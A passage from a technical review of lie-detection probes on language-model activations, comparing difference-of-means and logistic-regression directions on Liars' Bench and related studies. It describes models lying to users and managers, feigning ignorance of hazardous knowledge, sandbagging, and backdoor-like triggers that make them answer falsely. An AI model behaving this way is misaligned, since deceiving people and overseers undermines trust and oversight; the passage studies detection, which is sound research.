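| Cities | Difference of means | 0.72 | 1.28 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.95 | 1.41 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
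| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| *Likely* text | Logistic regression | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| *Likely* text | Difference of means | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

The difference of means had a larger effect than logistic regression in every comparison. At best, it shifted LLaMA-13B from answering TRUE with 77% probability, on average, to answering FALSE with 92%. Adding negated statements to the training data increased the effect for both methods. None of the training data involved Spanish, so the effect carried over to a new topic.

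Some of the gap between the methods may come from the size of the push. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that, by the probe's own score, adding it takes the average false statement to the average true one. For the difference of means, that vector is $d$ itself. For logistic regression, it is

$$\frac{w\cdot d}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w,$$

which is the part of $d$ that lies along $w$. It is always shorter than $d$ unless the two are parallel. The experiment therefore compares a longer push in one direction with a shorter push in another.

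The *likely* rows cast doubt on the view that a large effect identifies a truth direction. In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference of means from *likely* text had a false-to-true effect of 0.68, compared with 0.77 for the one trained on cities. In all four columns, it also did better than logistic regression trained on cities. Marks and Tegmark describe the effects of the *likely* probes as much smaller than those of the probes trained on true and false statements, which is right for logistic regression but doesn't fit these difference-of-means results.

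The choice of test may explain this. True Spanish translations are also probable text, so pushing the model toward "probable" could easily make it answer TRUE. Repeating the experiment on negated translations, where truth and probability diverge, would be more informative.

### Why logistic regression tilts

Marks and Tegmark also explain why logistic regression might miss the truth direction even when nothing in the training data is spuriously correlated with truth. Suppose a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature, the nuisance, along another that is not perpendicular to it. The nuisance varies from statement to statement but is equally common among true and false ones.

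The nuisance feature then cancels out of the difference of means, which points along the truth direction. But the truth and nuisance directions are not orthogonal, so projecting an activation onto the truth direction also picks up some of the nuisance feature, which adds noise to the score. Logistic regression can reduce this noise by tilting its weights away from the nuisance direction, but the weights then no longer point along the truth direction.

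The tilt is easiest to describe when a boundary can separate the training data perfectly. Without a penalty, the weights then grow without limit, as explained earlier, but their direction converges to that of the maximum-margin boundary, which is the boundary farthest from the nearest examples on either side.

Whether the tilt is a defect depends on how the direction is used. The tilted direction is better at classifying new statements from the same dataset, but it is the wrong one to use for finding the direction in which the model represents truth, or for pushing the model along it. On data of a different kind, either direction may do better.

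### The covariance correction

The same tilt can be added to the difference of means. Subtract each class's average from its own examples, pool what remains, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of the result. The corrected direction is

$$w_{\text{corr}} = \Sigma^{-1} d .$$

This is linear discriminant analysis, which Ronald Fisher published in 1936. It amounts to rescaling the space so that the pooled data vary equally in every direction, then projecting onto the difference of means in the rescaled space. Marks and Tegmark recommend the correction only for data from the same distribution as the training set.

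For a simple kind of data, logistic regression arrives at the same direction. Suppose both classes are Gaussian, with the same covariance $\Sigma$ and equal numbers of examples. Taking the ratio of the two densities, the quadratic terms cancel and leave

$$\log\frac{P(\text{true}\mid x)}{P(\text{false}\mid x)} = d^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x + \text{constant}.$$

Logistic regression models the log odds as a weighted sum of this form, so with unlimited data and no regularization penalty its weights are $\Sigma^{-1}d$. Marks and Tegmark prove a version of this result. Real activations are not exactly Gaussian, so the match is only approximate.

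If the nuisance varies along a single direction $u$ of length 1, with variance $\tau^2$, and everything else is noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the correction has a simple form:

$$\Sigma^{-1}d = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\left[d - \frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}\,(u\cdot d)\,u\right].$$

It removes a fraction $\tau^2/(\sigma^2+\tau^2)$ of the component of $d$ along the nuisance direction, which is nearly all of that component when the nuisance varies much more than the noise.

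In practice $\Sigma$ is hard to estimate. When each activation has 4,096 numbers and there are fewer examples than that, the estimate has no inverse, so anyone using the correction has to stabilize the estimate, for example by adding a small constant to each variance. The plain difference of means avoids this problem because it needs only two averages.

### How the penalty links the two methods

Stabilizing the covariance moves the corrected direction back toward $d$. As noted earlier, a strong L2 penalty does much the same to logistic regression. To see why, take the loss given there, and let $y_i=+1$ for the class whose average comes first in $d$. At the minimum, the gradient with respect to $w$ is zero, so

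$$\lambda w = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma\!\big(-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\big)\,y_i x_i ,$$

where $\sigma(\cdot)$ is the logistic function, not the noise level. When $\lambda$ is very large, the weights are close to zero. With balanced classes $b$ is close to zero too, and every example has nearly the same factor, $\sigma(0)=\tfrac12$. The sum then depends on the data only through the two class averages:

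$$\lambda w \approx \frac{1}{2n}\left(\frac n2\mu_1 - \frac n2\mu_2\right) = \frac{d}{4}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w \approx \frac{d}{4\lambda}.$$

Some software sums the loss over the $n$ examples instead of averaging it, in which case $w\approx \frac{n}{4\lambda}\,d$. For the earlier four-point example, where $d=(2,2)$ and $\lambda=10$, the formula for the averaged loss gives weights of $(0.05,\,0.05)$, close to the fitted weights of about $(0.046,\,0.048)$.

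Comparing the two methods therefore partly means comparing penalty settings, and "logistic regression" without a stated value of $\lambda$ could refer to a wide range of directions.

Preprocessing also affects the classifier's direction. Many researchers divide each coordinate of the activations by its standard deviation before fitting. With a strong penalty, the direction then approaches the difference of means in the rescaled coordinates. In the original coordinates, this is $d$ with each entry divided by that coordinate's variance, which partly corrects for covariance but ignores correlations between coordinates.

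### Two constructed examples

The following numbers are illustrations, not measurements. Each activation has two coordinates. Within each class, the noise has variance 0.25 in every direction, and a nuisance feature adds variance 4 along $u=(0.6,\,0.8)$. Let $\delta$ be the true-minus-false difference in the test data. For Gaussian classes with the same covariance, the AUROC of a direction $w$ is

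$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\delta}{\sqrt{2\,w^{\top}\Sigma w}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Here true statements should score higher than false ones.

| Example | Training difference | Test difference | Plain difference of means | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Same data | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| (a) New data | (2, 0) | (2, 3) | 0.86 | 0.48 |
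| (b) Same data | (3.8, 2.4) | (3.8, 2.4) | 0.95 | above 0.99 |
| (b) Confound reversed | (3.8, 2.4) | (0.2, −2.4) | 0.34 | 0.94 |

In example (a), the nuisance is unrelated to truth. The plain direction is $(2,0)$, and the nuisance adds noise to its scores. The corrected direction is proportional to $(1.32,\,-0.90)$, almost perpendicular to $u$, so it avoids most of that noise and separates true from false statements much better.

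But the correction assumes that true and false statements have the same average on the second coordinate. In the new data, true statements average 3 higher on it. The corrected detector gains $2\times1.32=2.64$ from the first coordinate and loses $3\times0.90=2.70$ on the second, so it does slightly worse than guessing. The plain direction gives the second coordinate no weight, so it performs exactly as before.

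Example (b) has the same truth difference of $(2,0)$, but true statements in the training data also happen to be higher on the nuisance feature, by $3u=(1.8,\,2.4)$, so the total difference is $(3.8,\,2.4)$. Both methods score very well on data of the same kind.

When the confound reverses, the difference becomes $(2,0)-3u=(0.2,\,-2.4)$. The plain direction's AUROC drops to 0.34, because more than half of that direction came from the confound. The corrected direction still scores 0.94. The nuisance varies a lot within each class, so the correction had removed most of it from the direction, even though the nuisance helped to predict the label.

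That protection disappears if the confound hardly varies within a class. Suppose every true statement in the training data contains a certain phrase and no false one does. If the variance along $u$ is then only ordinary noise, the correction has nothing to remove, so the two directions coincide. With the same differences as in (b), both score 0.06 after the reversal. The word "dishonest" in Zou and colleagues' contrasting instructions could be this kind of confound.

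Both methods can therefore pick up spurious correlates. Logistic regression and the covariance correction can reduce the weight of a confound that varies a lot within each class, but they also depend on how features happened to vary in the training data.

### Predicting transfer from covariance

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that covariance matters in a similar way in real activations. They built datasets of five kinds of true and false statements: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They compared the difference of means, logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and chose logistic regression for their main experiments based on how well the methods transferred between the five kinds. This choice is some evidence for logistic regression, but its advantage may have been small.

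They then asked whether the angle between two probes predicts how well a probe trained on one dataset works on another. The ordinary cosine between the weights was only a moderate guide, with an $R^2$ of 0.56. A version that takes account of the test data's covariance did far better, with an $R^2$ of 0.98:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\,w_B}} .$$

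Ying and colleagues leave the theory behind this result to future work, but the Gaussian case suggests one explanation. Let $w_A$ be a probe from another dataset and $w_B=\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ the best direction for the test data. Then $w_A\cdot\delta = w_A^{\top}\Sigma\,w_B$, and the AUROC formula becomes

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)\,\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\right).$$

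The square root measures how separable the test data are, so for a given test set only the adjusted cosine matters. (Ying and colleagues use the covariance of the whole test set, including the gap between the classes. This changes the scale but not the order in which probes rank.)

Ordinary cosine similarity is a poor guide to whether two probes rank statements similarly, because it treats all dimensions alike. The activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary appreciably along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes may differ in thousands of directions that have almost no effect on any score. The difference-of-means and logistic regression directions may therefore have a low cosine similarity and still rank most statements the same way.

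### How a truth direction could form

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) proposes that a model trained to predict text develops a direction for truth because false statements tend to appear near other false statements. A text that claims the moon landing was a hoax, for example, is more likely to say later that the Earth is flat. A model that keeps track of whether a text has been accurate so far can therefore predict the rest of it better.

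They checked this on 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false. Only 2.1% of the events were certainly false, but two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance.

They then trained small transformers on artificial sequences of four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and its attribute. Both attributes were correct in most sequences and random in the rest. The first pair therefore shows whether to expect the correct attribute in the second.

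Training had two phases. With 99% of sequences true, the model first memorized the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches and predicted them with near certainty, even when the first pair was false. Then, after about 7,500 batches, a linear separation between true and false sequences appeared abruptly. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the memorized attribute when the first pair was false.

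Ravfogel and colleagues traced how the separation arises in a simplified version of the model. The subject causes the model to retrieve the attribute it has memorized, and the attribute actually in the text enters with the opposite sign. If the two match, they largely cancel and leave a shorter vector than if they differ. At this stage, no linear boundary separates true from false. Layer normalization then divides each vector by its length. This makes the parts that all sequences share larger in true sequences than in false ones, so a linear boundary can separate them. Normalization also sharpens the model's next prediction when the text so far has been true.

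Ravfogel and colleagues present this as one possible mechanism and do not expect large models to work in exactly the same way, but some of its predictions hold in Llama-3-8B. Putting two false sentences before a factual statement, instead of two true ones, made the correct last word 4.55 times less probable. Adding three times the true-minus-false difference of means at layer 11 tended to make the correct word more probable, even after false sentences.

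"Truth" in the artificial data means the attribute that most often follows a subject in training. A direction that forms this way would register a mismatch between the text and what the model has memorized, whatever the reason. It could respond to a lie, but also to a misconception the model is quoting or a false line of dialogue in a story. But a common misconception might register as true.

### From false statements to lies

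Ying and colleagues tested whether truth probes detect lies. They asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a biography presenting the user as an expert who favoured a particular answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a sycophantic lie. Probes trained on the five kinds of true and false statement transferred well between those kinds, but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on these lies. Some of the switches may not have been lies, however, because an expert's opinion is evidence and the model may have revised its judgement of which answer was correct.

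The probes did equally badly on statements that followed an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues labelled the true statements as lies, because telling the truth went against the user's instruction. The label is debatable, since under the Liars' Bench definition a speaker who says what it believes is not lying. The score is still informative, because with these labels a probe that tracked factual truth perfectly would have an AUROC near 0, and one that tracked compliance with the instruction would have an AUROC near 1. A score of about 0.55 suggests that the probes did neither consistently.

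A probe trained on all the datasets together, including both kinds of lie, did well on all of them. This model therefore has a direction that works for both true statements and lies, but training on factual statements alone does not find it. This is similar to the case of negation, where adding negated statements to the training data cancelled a feature that plain statements could not separate from truth.

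Training a detector of false statements on more varied examples would not help it catch deception that contains no false statement. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three openly available models and found that some of them reliably mislead without stating anything false.

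## Mass-mean and logistic-regression probes compared on Liars' Bench

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues released in 2025, lets researchers test detectors on lies that the tested models wrote. Its 72,863 examples come from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Instruct and Gemma-3-27B-it. On-policy text, meaning text that the tested model wrote itself, matters for probes because a model reading someone else's lie may not be in the same internal state as one that is lying.

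In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared logistic regression with the difference of means, which they call the mass-mean probe, on four of the seven Liars' Bench datasets. Logistic regression performed better, but its whole advantage on Mistral comes from one dataset, and on average neither method beat chance.

### The seven datasets

A lie must contradict something the model believes. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* explains that the benchmark's creators establish this belief by asking the model the same thing several times without any pressure to lie. The datasets differ in what leads the model to lie. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes how two of them work, instructed deception and soft trigger. The last column of the table gives the AUROC that Al Zami and colleagues report for the benchmark's own Mean Probe on Llama.

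| Dataset | Situation | Example of a lie | Models | Mean Probe on Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | The system prompt tells the model to be honest or to deceive about a factual statement | Denying that Dakar is the name of a city | All four | 0.95 |
| Convincing game | The prompt tells the model to convince the user of something false about itself | Claiming to be human | Llama, Gemma | 1.00 |
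| Insider trading | The model plays a stock trader who has acted on an inside tip | Telling a manager that the trade relied on public information | Llama, Mistral, Gemma | 0.93 |
| Harm-pressure choice | A multiple-choice question on biology or computer security comes with a harmful purpose | Picking an option the model knows is wrong, to avoid helping with a weapon | Llama, Qwen, Mistral | 0.41 |
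| Harm-pressure knowledge report | The user asks only whether the model knows the answer to a hazardous question | "I do not know the answer", from a model that has shown it does | Llama, Qwen, Mistral | 0.12 |
| Gender secret | Fine-tuning teaches the model the user's gender and trains it to deny knowing | Saying it has no idea whether the user is a man or a woman | Llama, Mistral | 0.45 |
| Soft trigger | Fine-tuning makes the model answer true-or-false questions wrongly after certain openings | Answering wrongly because the prompt begins with an evening time | All four | – |

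The Mean Probe does well on the first three datasets, where the prompt encourages the lie. On the two harm-pressure datasets, where nobody asks the model to lie, the probe ranks honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

Some of the labels are uncertain. Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) tested whether models with a supposed belief about the user's gender act on it in tasks outside their training. The Liars' Bench models acted on it much less than the models Cooney and colleagues trained, so their denials may be trained responses with no belief behind them. Cooney and colleagues also report label noise in the harm-pressure data. Their definition of lying is stricter too. It requires a model to know during the conversation that it is lying, whereas Liars' Bench accepts a contradictory belief from any context.

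### The benchmark's own detectors

The Mean Probe is a logistic regression trained on Zou and colleagues' contrasting honesty instructions, not a difference of means. Its name presumably refers to averaging over the tokens of a response. The Follow-Up Probe adds the question "Was your last response deceptive?", fills in "No" as the model's answer and reads the activation there. The Upper-Bound Probe is trained on the benchmark's own examples, so it shows what a probe can do when its training data includes lies of the same kind.

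At the benchmark's threshold, which allows a 1% false alarm rate on ordinary answers, probes trained on the contrasting instructions had balanced accuracy close to chance on most datasets. Their AUROC was not much better than chance on models other than Llama. The Mean Probe's AUROC averaged 0.682 over Llama's five datasets that involve no fine-tuning, but 0.527 to 0.570 on the other three models.

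On Llama's knowledge reports, the Upper-Bound Probe reached an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.12 for the Mean Probe and 0.14 for the Follow-Up Probe. A language model that judged the transcripts was the best detector overall but could not detect these lies, because "I do not know the answer" looks the same whether or not it is true.

### Two directions from the same examples

Moustafa and colleagues trained their probes on labelled examples in the benchmark's style and 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 created by Cundy and Gleave. DolusChat's lies are split roughly equally among fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, but the main experiment, on Mistral, used only the fabrications. The team trained on the activations of individual tokens and tested on averages over whole responses. They took activations from a fifth of the way through the model, as in Liars' Bench, and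 from about two-thirds of the way through.

The comparison also included three other probes. Truth2D, following Bürger and colleagues, uses one direction for truth and another for polarity. INLP repeatedly fits a linear classifier and removes the direction it finds. The truncated polynomial classifier (TPC) adds products of pairs of activation values to the usual weighted sum.

The table shows AUROCs on Mistral, with the shallower layer first in each cell.

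| Dataset | Logistic regression | Mass-mean | Truth2D | INLP | TPC | Follow-up | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.62 / 0.44 | 0.73 / 0.80 | 0.74 / 0.82 | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.54 / 0.55 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Gender secret | 0.40 / 0.56 | 0.44 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.61 | 0.41 / 0.55 | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.43 / 0.29 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.62 / 0.31 | 0.64 / 0.32 | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.52 / 0.38 | 0.47 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.82 |
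| Knowledge report | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.14 / 0.19 | 0.14 / 0.15 | 0.14 / 0.15 | 0.16 / 0.12 | 0.42 / 0.12 | 0.94 / 0.95 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.93 |

Moustafa and colleagues conclude that mass-mean is generally the weakest of the structured probes (mass-mean, Truth2D, INLP and TPC). They suggest that the difference of means does not keep enough of the information that separates lies from honest answers.

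The averages give this only modest support. Mass-mean trails TPC by 0.01, and the two are level at the shallower layer. The gap between mass-mean and logistic regression is larger, at 0.065 before rounding, but it comes entirely from the convincing game dataset. Without that dataset, logistic regression averages 0.36 and mass-mean 0.37.

The convincing game is also an odd dataset for deciding between the methods. According to Al Zami and colleagues, Liars' Bench has no convincing-game data for Mistral, so the text was probably written by Llama or Gemma. If so, the one large difference between the methods was measured on lies that another model wrote and Mistral only read.

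The difference is probably not due to chance in the test sample. Llama's version of the dataset has 167 lies and 100 honest answers. At that sample size, the AUROC of a useless detector has a standard error of about 0.04, and the gap at the deeper layer is 0.40. A reversed confound, like the one in the second constructed example in the previous section, could produce such a gap, but Moustafa and colleagues did not test for one.

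On the other three datasets, the two methods differ by at most 0.06. Moustafa and colleagues did not run extensive significance tests, so it is unclear whether differences of this size would persist with another sample of 1,000 training examples.

Layer mattered more than method on harm-pressure choice. Between the two depths, logistic regression fell from 0.64 to 0.31 and mass-mean from 0.62 to 0.31. Two depths are too few to tell how either method would do at its best layer. In Al Zami and colleagues' experiments with Mistral, logistic regression probes trained on one dataset and tested on others averaged 0.638 at layer 18, 0.716 at layer 20 and 0.656 at layer 22. Moustafa and colleagues did not test any layers in that part of the model.

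Averages are also hard to interpret when they include AUROCs below 0.5. At the deeper layer, mass-mean scores 0.19 on the knowledge reports and logistic regression scores 0.13. The higher score raises mass-mean's average, but both probes rank most pairs of answers backwards.

### Why the recall figures mislead

Moustafa and colleagues also report that recall at a threshold of 0.5 averages 0.48 for logistic regression and 0.24 for mass-mean, but this comparison is unfair to mass-mean.

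Logistic regression learns an offset that places 0.5 at the boundary between its training classes, whereas the midpoint threshold for a projection onto the difference of means could be any number. On harm-pressure choice at the shallower layer, the two methods rank answers almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.62. Yet logistic regression flags 96% of the lies and mass-mean flags none, a difference explained almost entirely by the thresholds.

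High recall can be just as misleading, because a probe can catch most lies by flagging most answers. The reported figures put a lower limit on the false alarms. Suppose a probe flags a share $r$ of the lies and a share $f$ of the honest answers. Every flagged lie outranks every unflagged honest answer, and such pairs make up $r(1-f)$ of the total. The AUROC is therefore at least $r(1-f)$, which gives

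$$f \ge 1-\frac{\text{AUROC}}{r}.$$

Both probes flag too many honest answers to be usable at these thresholds. At the deeper layer, mass-mean flags 90% of the convincing-game lies, but its AUROC is 0.44, so it must also flag at least half of the honest answers. On harm-pressure choice, logistic regression has a recall of 0.96 but flags at least a third of honest answers. At the deeper layer, its recall on that dataset is 0.76, and it flags at least 59% of honest answers.

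### Gemma-2 and the upper bound

Moustafa and colleagues ran a second comparison on Gemma-2-27B, at layer 31 of 46, this time training on all three kinds of DolusChat lie. They tested both the ordinary activations and sparse features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each activation as 131,072 features, most of them zero. Each cell below gives the AUROC on ordinary activations, then on sparse features.

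| Dataset | Logistic regression | Mass-mean | TPC | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.53 / 0.63 | 0.69 / 0.66 | 0.92 / 0.92 |
| Gender secret | 0.51 / 0.46 | 0.44 / 0.45 | 0.48 / 0.43 | 0.77 / 0.78 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.48 / 0.48 | 0.48 / 0.49 | 0.51 / 0.52 | 0.61 / 0.61 |
| Knowledge report | 0.35 / 0.31 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.54 / 0.48 | 0.79 / 0.76 |

On ordinary activations, logistic regression averages 0.50 and mass-mean 0.46, and most of the gap again comes from the convincing game. On sparse features, both average 0.48. TPC, which was close to the bottom on Mistral, does best here, averaging 0.54 over both versions. Because the methods find so little signal, their ranking changes from one model to the next.

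Liars' Bench includes four models, among them the later Gemma-3 but not Gemma-2-27B, so other models generated all the lies in this test. Gemma-2 may lack information that those models had, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a probe would miss Gemma-2's own lies.

For the upper bound, Moustafa and colleagues split each test set in half, trained a logistic regression on one half and tested it on the other. The high scores show that a linear probe can separate the two classes after training on examples from the same dataset. However, the upper bound uses different activations, taken after the follow-up question about deception, so it doesn't show how well the mass-mean and logistic regression probes could have done.

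It may not detect lying either. The clearest sign is its AUROC of 0.77 on the gender-secret data with Gemma-2. That model was never fine-tuned on the secret, so it has no hidden knowledge of the user's gender for a probe to find. The probe must be separating the two classes by something in the text.

Repeated statements could also raise the upper bound. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, point out that a statement appears in several transcripts from each model. A random split would put the same statement in both halves. Goyal, Cen and Ho trained small neural networks on the benchmark and found that access to a model's hidden layers helped a great deal on the kinds of lie in the training data, but access to more layers did not always help on unseen kinds.

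### What the inversion says about the training data

On Mistral's knowledge reports, every probe trained with the DolusChat fabrications scores between 0.12 and 0.19, except the follow-up probe at the shallower layer. Moustafa and colleagues infer that a model represents direct fabrications and false denials of hazardous knowledge in opposite ways.

There is a simpler explanation. Nearly all the lies in this dataset are denials, and nearly all the honest answers are admissions of knowledge. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies deny knowing the answer, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. Suppose a detector ignores lying altogether and gives every denial a low score and everything else a high one. Counting ties as half, its AUROC would be

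$$\frac12\left(1 + \frac{135}{2000} - \frac{125}{139}\right) \approx 0.08 .$$

A probe could learn something like this from ordinary fabrications. Fabricated answers sound confident, whereas honest responses are more likely to include statements such as "I do not know." If DolusChat has this pattern, any probe trained on it will score such statements as honest. Al Zami and colleagues tested this kind of explanation for other probes by comparing lies and honest denials with identical wording.

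Random directions can also be about as strongly inverted as any of these probes. Their range in Llama's middle layer reached 0.926 on the knowledge reports, and reversing a direction that scores 0.926 gives 0.074. If Mistral's activations are similar, a score of 0.13 is not evidence that the probe has learned anything about lying, even with the sign reversed.

Both probes also invert at the shallower layer, where each scores 0.14, although the mass-mean probe uses only two averages and the logistic-regression probe fits every weight. The inversion is therefore more likely to come from something they share, such as the training examples or the layer, than from either method of choosing a direction.

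The training data and the layer can both change the result. When Moustafa and colleagues trained logistic regression on different kinds of lie, training on omissions gave the best results on the knowledge reports at both depths. That would make sense if leaving something out resembles denying knowledge more than inventing an answer does. Training on a mixture of all three kinds was not the best option for any dataset. Al Zami and colleagues' logistic regression probe on Llama inverted on the knowledge reports at layer 20 but not at layer 40. In the middle layer of Mistral, a difference of means built from role-play scored 0.758 on the knowledge reports, so that method does not always invert on them.

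Reversing the sign of an inverted detector would work only if the user knew in advance which kind of lie to expect. At the deeper layer, it would raise logistic regression's score from 0.13 to 0.87 on the knowledge reports but lower it from 0.84 to 0.16 on the convincing game.

Another possible cause is that Mistral and Gemma-2 did not generate most of the text their probes were trained on. Training on a model's own lies seems to help. Al Zami and colleagues replaced the contrasting honesty instructions with Llama's own lies and honest answers, which raised a logistic regression probe's average over five datasets from 0.778 to 0.878. The new examples also differed in other ways, including their prompts, so the gain may not come only from using Llama's own text.

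*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) shows that training on on-policy lies is not enough to make a detector generalize. Hopkins and colleagues collected lies from open models in 12 settings and fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to say whether they had lied. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so these detectors are far more flexible than a linear probe. Their AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data but reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Detectors trained on a model claiming it could not do one task did transfer to a model deliberately playing bad chess. In both cases, the model pretends to be less able than it is. Such surface similarities predicted transfer better than the researchers' own categories of lie did.

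## Role-play activations as stored patterns for lie detection

A probe trained on fabricated answers can do well on one dataset but score honest answers as more deceptive than lies on another, as several did on Liars' Bench. Building a detector without a dataset of lies is one way to avoid fitting it to one dataset's quirks. A researcher asks the model to play honest and dishonest characters, stores its average activation for each character, and scores new text along the difference between the two groups. This is a template detector because it has no fitted weights.

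The method builds on research into the characters language models can play. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) treats a chatbot as a model predicting what a character called the Assistant would say, and extracts activation vectors for hundreds of other characters. Anthropic's *persona vectors*, which also come from comparing activations, represent traits such as evil or sycophancy (insincere flattery).

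Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, applied the idea to lie detection. They assume that a model infers what kind of speaker is talking and then writes what that speaker would. If so, an activation pattern for "deceptive speaker" should appear in many situations, regardless of topic or format.

### From roles to a direction

Mahadik and Skapars used eight deceptive roles and seven honest ones. All the deceptive roles deceive by controlling what they disclose. For example, the spin doctor puts favourable facts first and leaves out damaging context, and the gatekeeper decides what information gets through. The honest roles include an archivist, a fact checker and a whistleblower.

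Every role answered the same 10 questions under two versions of its instructions. One question asks what to include when handing over a project whose earlier warnings reflect badly on the speaker but still matter. For each role $p$, Mahadik and Skapars averaged the activations over the tokens of each response and then over the 20 responses, which gives a stored vector $v_p$. Averaging the stored vectors within each group gives $\bar v_{\text{deceptive}}$ and $\bar v_{\text{honest}}$. The direction is

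$$d = \bar v_{\text{deceptive}} - \bar v_{\text{honest}} ,$$

and the score of a new response is its projection onto $d$. This is a difference of means in which every role counts equally, however many responses it contributes.

The method needs no labelled lies, but someone must decide which roles are deceptive. It also does not check that those roles involve lying. A spin doctor who leaves things out may never state anything false, and so may not be lying under the Liars' Bench definition.

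Mahadik and Skapars also ran PCA on the stored vectors. The first component can serve as a detector by itself, and the first three can serve as coordinates for a trained classifier. Logistic regression then takes three numbers per response instead of the full activation, so it fits only three weights and an offset. If most of the irrelevant features in a training set lie outside those three dimensions, as hoped, the classifier cannot use them.

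### Results on small Llama models

The main experiments used layer 14 of Llama 3.2-3B. The first component cleanly separated the deceptive roles from the honest ones, and the default assistant fell near the honest group. This separation could partly reflect tone and vocabulary, because a spin doctor and an archivist differ in those as well as in honesty.

Performance on other datasets is a better test. Mahadik and Skapars used five deception datasets, including three from Liars' Bench (the convincing game, instructed deception and harm-pressure choice). They report that the first component and the difference between the groups both transferred to these datasets better than chance, and more consistently than the later components.

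They then trained logistic regression on each dataset and tested it on the others. Using the three persona coordinates instead of the full activations improved the results for most pairs of training and test sets, especially where the classifier trained on full activations had transferred badly. Performance sometimes fell when the training and test examples came from the same dataset, as one would expect from discarding features that help only within that dataset.

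Parallel experiments on sycophancy contrasted five roles, such as a flatterer and a yes-man, with five others, such as a critic and a skeptic. Combining all the harmful roles on one side and all the harmless ones on the other produced coordinates that helped classifiers transfer between deception and sycophancy.

These results are preliminary. One of the deception test sets has only 40 examples. With 20 lies and 20 honest answers, the AUROC of a detector no better than chance has a standard error of about 0.09. Mahadik and Skapars repeated the experiments on Llama 3-8B with broadly similar results, but they describe that check as secondary because the role-play used to build its axes came from the 3B model. They also tried several other families of deceptive roles and found that adding roles did not steadily improve performance.

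### The same method on a 70B model

Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt the method for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using more prompts and adding a filter for the role-play responses. They used five versions of the instructions for each role and had the model answer 30 questions in each role. Another Llama model graded how clearly each response played its role. The stored averages include only the 3,599 responses, out of 5,250, that received the top grade.

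They also added 10 roles, because the original contrast inverted on the harm-pressure knowledge reports at layer 20, with an AUROC of 0.148. Nearly all the lies in that dataset are false denials of knowledge, and none of the original deceptive roles specializes in such denials. Four of the new roles know the answer and claim not to, such as the amnesiac witness and the feigned novice. Of the other six, three don't know the answer and admit it, and three know the answer and give it. The widened contrast has 12 deceptive roles and 13 honest ones.

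For comparison, they trained a separate logistic regression classifier on the full activations from each of six datasets and tested it on the other five. Five of the datasets came from Liars' Bench, and the sixth used Zou and colleagues' contrasting honesty instructions. At layer 40, the middle of the model, the classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.983 on new examples from their own dataset but 0.732 on the others. The classifiers did worse than chance in 6 of the 30 pairs of training and test datasets.

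The table gives AUROCs on each test set at layer 40. For logistic regression, each figure is an average over classifiers trained on the other datasets.

| Test set | Logistic regression, one training dataset | Original contrast | Widened contrast | Sycophancy contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.787 | 0.865 | 0.912 | 0.998 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.571 | 0.581 | 0.712 | 0.751 |
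| Knowledge report | 0.584 | 0.593 | 0.912 | 0.167 |
| Insider trading | 0.800 | 0.979 | 0.980 | 0.985 |
| Instructed deception | 0.827 | 0.974 | 0.978 | 0.948 |
| Honesty instructions | 0.824 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Transfer | 0.732 | 0.832 | 0.916 | 0.663 |
| Transfer without the knowledge reports | 0.758 | 0.880 | 0.917 | 0.936 |

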